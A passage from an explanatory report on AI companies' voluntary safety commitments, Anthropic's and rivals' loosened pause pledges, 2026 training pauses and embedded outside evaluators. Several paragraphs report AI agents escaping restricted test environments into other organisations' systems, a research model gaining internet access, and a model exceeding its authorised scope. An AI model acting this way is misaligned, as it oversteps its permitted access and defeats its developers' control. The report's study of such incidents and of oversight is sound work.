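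The accord had no deadlines until December 2026. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines with them, according to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
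| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 (an aim) |

The task force's own report on AI's risks and opportunities is due at about the same time, 120 days after Trump announced the group on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

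### Which promises companies kept

Companies most reliably kept promises that also helped them sell their products. All 16 signatories of the White House pledge reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. None adequately supported public understanding of the technology, work that brings in little revenue and that the pledge described only in general terms.

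Companies also seem more likely to keep a pledge that sets a specific task and a date. Five companies published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, while the White House pledge, which had no dates, produced no comparable rush. But a company can meet a deadline with a thin document, and xAI missed its second deadline after the summit, when fewer people were watching.

Companies may also be more likely to keep a pledge when a specific party is waiting for them to act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the US government. Both had signed separate agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models directly. The other 14 companies had made the same general promise to share information but had no such agreement.

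Industry groups could have a similar effect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, averaged 74% in the scoring study, compared with about 41% for the other ten companies. But the members are OpenAI, Anthropic and four of the world's largest technology companies. They can afford staff to write safety documents, so membership may explain little of the difference.

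Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what counts as compliance and give different duties to companies that do different work. They also recommend that each company publish a report within six months on what it has done, including what it would not have done without the pledge.

Even with better reporting, a company would be free to ignore the results. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a stricter test of accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, make it explain itself to a competent body and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Rost compares six ways of overseeing AI, from sentencing software to medical devices, and rates the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. One person made all the ratings, but this one is hard to dispute on consequences, because none of the three government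 pledges contains a penalty.

The December dates make the 2026 accord easier to check than when the companies signed it. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to learn whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its directors have met. They may not learn what the auditor found, because the steps CNA lists don't include publishing the findings.

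## Companies' own safety frameworks and how they were loosened

A **safety framework** is a company's own published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul mostly follow a design that Anthropic introduced in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund. A company that writes its rules early doesn't yet know how much a dangerous model would earn, so it should find strict rules easier to set at that point than to keep later.

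### One threshold in five steps

A complete framework has a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a decision-maker and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. Anthropic's rules on known types of chemical and biological weapons, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), work as follows:

1. The threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
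2. To test for this, Anthropic's staff evaluate what the model can do and write up the evidence. The policy does not fix the tests or pass marks in advance.
3. The safeguards include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic calls the package ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.
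4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.
5. If the safeguards were missing, Anthropic used to promise that it would stop. It now promises to maintain ASL-3, but Williams and Freund think it unclear whether it would pause if it could not.

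In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed this threshold. It switched on ASL-3 as a precaution and released the model, so the fifth step never applied. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. In the list of revisions attached to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains the change by saying that this weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

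Anthropic had made a similar change in 2024. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic disclosed both changes, and each may have been sensible, but in both cases it could rewrite the standard it had to meet.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026.

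The promise had always had an exception. A **competitor clause** lets a company relax a safeguard because a rival has not adopted it or is close behind. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's clause through three versions:

| Version | When Anthropic could proceed with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
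| 2024 | When another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 2026 | By default, except in two situations described below |

The last change made weaker safeguards Anthropic's default. The company now promises to raise them only if its rivals are careful or far behind. Previously, it started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless.

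Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a convincing case that they have contained catastrophic risk. This applies only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic also says it will try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it doesn't promise to delay anything while it does so.

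These promises don't cover a close race in which even one rival is careless, which is roughly the race Amodei describes. If every lab adopted the same clause, none would have to be careful first. In the trust game, both players would be waiting for proof that the other had already chosen to be careful.

Later revisions made the change look less severe but did not restore the promise. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. By July it had written that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the clause does not cover. A company can pause without a policy that allows it to, so this is a statement of intent.

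Anthropic also changed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

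Under the July wording, a model crosses the higher line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If models normally became nine times more capable each year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times more capable in a year. Anthropic would not count AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes. It dropped the old line when it was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed it. The timing does not prove that Anthropic moved the line to avoid crossing it, and the company says it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

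Some other changes tightened the rules. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models that pose significant extra risk. If the company wants to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

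Anthropic has also published a list of safety goals and met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to be at least as good at this as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. But Anthropic chooses the goals, describes them as non-binding and grades its own results. Meeting them also costs the company much less than stopping work on a model would.

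### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The wording of the other three companies' frameworks differs in important ways.

| Company | First version | Later change |
|---|---|---|
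| OpenAI | December 2023: no release if the risk remains above "medium" after safeguards, and no further development if it remains above "high" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: would put work on hold, or take other steps to keep a model below the threshold, if safeguards were not ready | February 2025: a hold is only one possible response, and adopting the safeguards may depend on whether others do |
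| Meta | February 2025: no release of a "high" risk model, and no further development of a "critical" one, unless safeguards reduce the risk | By June 2026: weakened or voided its pause pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute |

Before using its competitor clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 clause because OpenAI would still start from the stricter standard, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

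Google DeepMind loosened its framework partly by changing one verb. In 2024 it said what it would do if its safeguards were not ready in time, but in 2025 it said only what its response might include. Even the 2024 version allowed an alternative to stopping.

Meta's first framework had no explicit competitor clause, but it counted only the dangers that a model would "uniquely" make possible. If anyone could already download a rival's model that gave attackers the same help, Meta's model might not cross the threshold. A rival's careless release could therefore loosen Meta's restrictions even if Meta didn't revise its framework.

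Another weakness is how the frameworks assign decisions about safety. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisory group. The institute also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach to a decision about release.

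### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main reason was its fear that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also argued that the old policy encouraged self-deception. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could bring enormous costs, so the company had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. This is the self-serving bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found among their students. In theory, Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to shut down its business.

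Some of the promised safeguards had also proved harder than expected. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, stressed how much work ASL-3 had taken and said that the highest standard of security, meant to protect models from the best-equipped attackers, was not yet possible. He also thought adequate regulation was unlikely.

Williams and Freund accept that the competitive problem is real, but they argue that a company that stopped would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, which might push governments to act. Publishing a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending the release would hardly have the same effect. Anthropic argues mainly that it would lose influence by pausing alone, and it gives little weight to the influence that the pause itself might have.

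They also argued in March 2026 that if rivals were the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for rules that bound everyone. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because in November Amodei called for legislation that would let regulators block the training and release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

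Another complaint is about candour. Karnofsky acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the policy had always allowed revisions. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. People who joined the company or defended it because of the pause commitment have some reason to trust its next promise less.

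Even so, Williams and Freund narrowly side with Anthropic. They already doubted that it would ever have paused, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but in making it they admit that the original promise was never very credible. They add that Anthropic could easily have made promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

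In November 2026, after dropping the promise, Anthropic still voluntarily held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the term **time inconsistency** for the problem that a plan can look best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams to protect them. Once the houses are there, protecting them is the better choice, so the government builds the dams, even though its values haven't changed and it may have meant what it said. People who foresee this build their houses despite the announcement.

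A pause commitment can fail in the same way. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of crossing a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Pausing would then cost it $20 billion, so the expected cost of the promise is $4 billion. If people believe the promise, it brings in recruits, customers and political goodwill worth $5 billion. On average, the company is $1 billion better off making and keeping the promise than making none.

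Then the company crosses the threshold. It has already received the $5 billion. Pausing would now cost it $20 billion, while breaking its word would cost, say, $8 billion in lost reputation, so on financial grounds it breaks its word. If recruits and customers can work this out in advance, they will not believe the promise, and the company will not get the $5 billion either. It would have been better off if it could have made the promise binding.

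The promise would be credible only if these costs changed or the company no longer controlled the decision. There are several ways to do this.

- The penalty could be larger. A company might deposit money that it would forfeit, or face a fine set by law. If outsiders noticed only half of all breaches, a penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to outweigh a $20 billion pause. A threshold that only the company can measure therefore needs a much larger penalty.
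- The pause could be cheaper. If rivals had to stop too, it might cost only $5 billion, and the $8 billion loss of reputation would be enough to make the company keep its promise. Anthropic's preference for joint action makes sense on this point.
- Somebody else could decide. An outside body with the power to halt a training run would not care about the company's lost sales.
- The company could make its promise harder to rewrite, for instance by requiring a year's notice or an outsider's consent before loosening it.

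Anthropic's policy does little to bind the company. The board can change the policy whenever it chooses, after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

Time inconsistency does not fully explain the 2026 rewrite. The term means wanting to abandon a plan without having learned anything new, and Anthropic says it learned a good deal, especially about the difficulty of security. But its main reason was that a careless rival might press ahead, and it already knew about that danger. It had planned for an extreme version in 2023 and a much more ordinary one in 2024. Anthropic also rewrote its promise before a pause was due. The theory predicts this, because rewriting a promise early usually does less damage to a company's reputation than breaking it.

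### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded evidence collected up to 3 June, most of it public. Five companies also answered a survey.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score, out of about 4 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
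| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades are the judgments of reviewers who each chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. When it released the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" (quoted in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

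The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The importance of the retreat is more debatable. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, says companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the texts, which permit such a release in some circumstances but contain no plans for one.

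A customer or regulator who looked only at the overall grades would miss the retreat. Anthropic's grade was the same as in December 2025, before the company dropped its promise, and Meta's rose. Reviewers gave credit for detailed frameworks, testing and openness, all of which a company can improve while weakening its promises.

### A share of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over four years. The promise sounded unusually precise, and computing power is the resource every team at a frontier lab wants.

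OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never delivered the promised share.

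Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it published neither its total computing power nor how much the team received. The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had as of July 2023. If the total grew tenfold after that, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI still has until July 2027 to keep its promise, but the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists.

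### Military use

Several companies also loosened their restrictions on military uses of their AI. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, although its licence terms had prohibited military use. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Google too cited rivals, saying that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI.

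The Future of Life Institute also counts Anthropic among the companies that gradually reversed course, and says that all four came to seek defence partnerships. A company can have good reasons to change its mind. Some people think that helping a democratic government defend itself is a duty, and a ban on military work is not the same as protection against catastrophic accidents. But the reversals are fairly clear evidence that voluntary promises can be weak. Each company could edit the document containing its ban by itself, and the companies withdrew the bans as defence work became more attractive.

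Narrower limits replaced some of the bans, and Anthropic later gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But even the supplier can have trouble checking whether customers follow such limits. The institute cites a report that an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the report, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision.

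## Cases in which companies accepted a cost

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits on military use is one of several decisions in 2026 that made a frontier lab lose money or time. Most of the other decisions followed accidents.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

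The contract was worth at most about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The label threatened to cost the company much more, because it also pressured defence contractors to stop using Claude.

Amodei said that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so the company was defending an existing position. But Anthropic could have rewritten its rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had, and no accident had forced its decision. Amodei argued partly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That argument doesn't apply to surveillance, where the danger may be that models are too capable.

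### What OpenAI stopped

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of restricted environments and into other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each run resume once it was secured. On 7 August OpenAI said separately that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

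OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts", but smaller-scale training continued.

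OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was an estimate for monitoring, which requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI must keep paying for monitoring after a pause ends.

The August measures don't seem to have hurt sales at first. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, and the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its warning.

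OpenAI had already committed to some of this in its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development for this reason. OpenAI was slightly stricter than the rule required, because it acted while still unsure that Astra had reached the threshold. But the rule does not specify which work must stop or for how long, so OpenAI's leaders decide both.

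OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on about 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The framework's rule about safeguards during development arguably required this halt too, though OpenAI again decided what the halt should cover.

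This pause ended well before December. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had assessed its repairs itself. The day before the disclosure, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

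OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The framework forbids releasing highly capable models until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks, so this decision also had some basis in a written rule.

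Shelving the model may have cost more than either training pause, since new models drive sales. OpenAI's sales stalled that autumn, though weaker demand or stronger competition could also explain the stall.

### Anthropic and Meta

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Claude models had been involved in some of the summer's breaches. Anthropic was not obliged to pause, because it had dropped its general promise to do so six months earlier. The pause probably delayed some of its training by a few weeks. Stopping the evaluations was a precaution, but it also reduced outside checks on the models.

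Meta's case is harder to judge. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series for safety and security reasons. Meta had already loosened its own pause pledge, so the delay was probably voluntary. It also cost Meta relatively little, because the company earns most of its money from advertising and loses few sales when a model is late. Companies often delay products that aren't good enough, and the evidence that Meta's reason was safety is mainly Zuckerberg's own statement. He also used the delay to suggest that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

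### Why they stopped

Technical need explains the training pauses best. A lab whose models break out of their test environments can't trust its own network, so it would have to stop and make repairs even if it cared only about profit. OpenAI restarted research workloads as each met the new security standard, which fits this explanation. But it moved safety work to the secure systems before research that might have earned more. Even the GPT-6.1 Astra case has a commercial explanation, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

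The companies also had reason to fear legal action. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that kept training as usual after such a breach would be harder to defend in court. But fear of legal action does not explain Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon, which brought the company into conflict with the government.

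Some critics suspected that Amodei and Altman were trying to win over investors before their companies' share offerings, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Anthropic did go public within months. The suspicion fits OpenAI less well, because it postponed its listing, saying it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued. It could still have been hoping to repair its reputation first.

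Conscience is the hardest motive to detect, because a conscientious company would also repair its network and worry about lawsuits. The best evidence for it is the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic gave up money and angered a powerful customer when it could have quietly changed a policy. Its stand may have pleased its staff and other customers, but it could hardly have known in advance that this would make up for the loss.

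OpenAI probably had several motives. Its engineers may have wanted a secure network, its lawyers may have wanted evidence that the company had taken care, and some of its managers may have been frightened.

### The call to slow down together

All these companies acted alone and for a short time, but some people in the industry wanted rival companies to slow down together. Employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, because investing more in safety was not enough on its own.

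Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what badly behaved agents could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more powerful agents of this kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

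He proposed three steps. Each lab would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times lists the agreements he had in mind, from easiest to hardest:

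1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests for dangerous abilities before release;
3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself;
4. a broad slowdown, or even a pause.

The speed limit would be hard to verify. Amodei compared it to Cold War limits on missiles, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out that satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

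Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. He acknowledged that monitoring and other safety measures would slow progress at significant cost, but thought they were well worth it. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. He thus went further than Amodei on acting alone, though he did not specify how much OpenAI would slow down.

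Musk replied, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the summer's breaches, which happened during internal work. Zuckerberg thought each company could manage its own delays. Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House accord two weeks later, but his company did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment on it.

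Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". His position mattered because the second step depended on his government's help and the third on its diplomacy. The accord he then arranged did not cover the pace of development.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the slowdown. A limit on everyone's speed tends to favour whoever is ahead when it begins. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea.

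### Evaluators inside the labs

The **embedded evaluator**, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, is the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident's timing supports it.

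Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator, an awkward choice. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs.

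In October Anthropic admitted six people from the nonprofit METR on much better terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilot agreements with four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

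| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would, except on a few subjects such as customer data | Freely with approved staff; with others, only after involving OpenAI |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

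Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The right gives readers some protection because they can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine.

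Under one of the other three agreements, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, choosing its own priorities within agreed limits. Under another, Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Under the third, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire agreement looks like contract work.

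He welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

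A dispute with former staff has added to the doubts. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

By December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had a pilot that fell short of "employee-like access". Google, Meta and xAI had signed only the accord's looser commitment. In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators check practices, help assess models and report incidents, but do not decide whether a lab may continue training.

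### Before and after an accident

Anthropic made two of the costliest decisions in February, before the summer's breaches, when it refused the Pentagon's terms and began holding back its Mythos model. The training pauses all came after the breaches, as did the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies can therefore show restraint before harm is visible, but the clearest examples come from one company, the one whose brand depended most on safety.

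The slowdown on Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI acted on test results, before Astra itself was known to have harmed anyone. But it did so within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, when its managers had just seen what a less capable model could do, so it's impossible to tell whether the framework alone would have led to the slowdown.

An accident makes caution easier, partly because it helps settle whether a danger is real and so leaves managers less room to believe what suits them. It also draws attention from prosecutors, reporters and worried customers, which makes carrying on more expensive. It can also lead rivals to stop at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August, so stopping puts each at less of a disadvantage.

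The restraint that followed was brief. OpenAI made two broad pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, and Anthropic later postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks. Amodei had asked for a year or two. A few weeks is enough to repair a known weakness in a network, but probably not to find out whether much more capable models will do what their developers intend.

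## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI's executives chose how long the company's 2026 pauses would last. Legally, they answer to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can stop it from releasing a model. These powers go well beyond what the law requires of a company with a public purpose, but in 2023 staff, investors and a business partner forced the nonprofit's board to reverse its most important decision.

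### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. Directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. The statute doesn't rank the three or specify how much profit to give up for the benefit.

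This lets a PBC's directors put safety before profit, but they also run little legal risk if they do the opposite. Suppose a board can either release a model now or test it for four more months and lose $2 billion in sales. It can lawfully do either, provided that the directors inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and do not make a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict. If directors without a conflict still fail to balance the interests, the law does not normally treat the failure as disloyalty or bad faith, so they are unlikely to pay damages personally.

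Few people can sue the directors over the balancing duty, because a lawsuit requires shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion, so nearly everyone who could sue today is a large investor hoping for a profit. If OpenAI's shares traded on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million would be enough, and a modest pension fund could sue.

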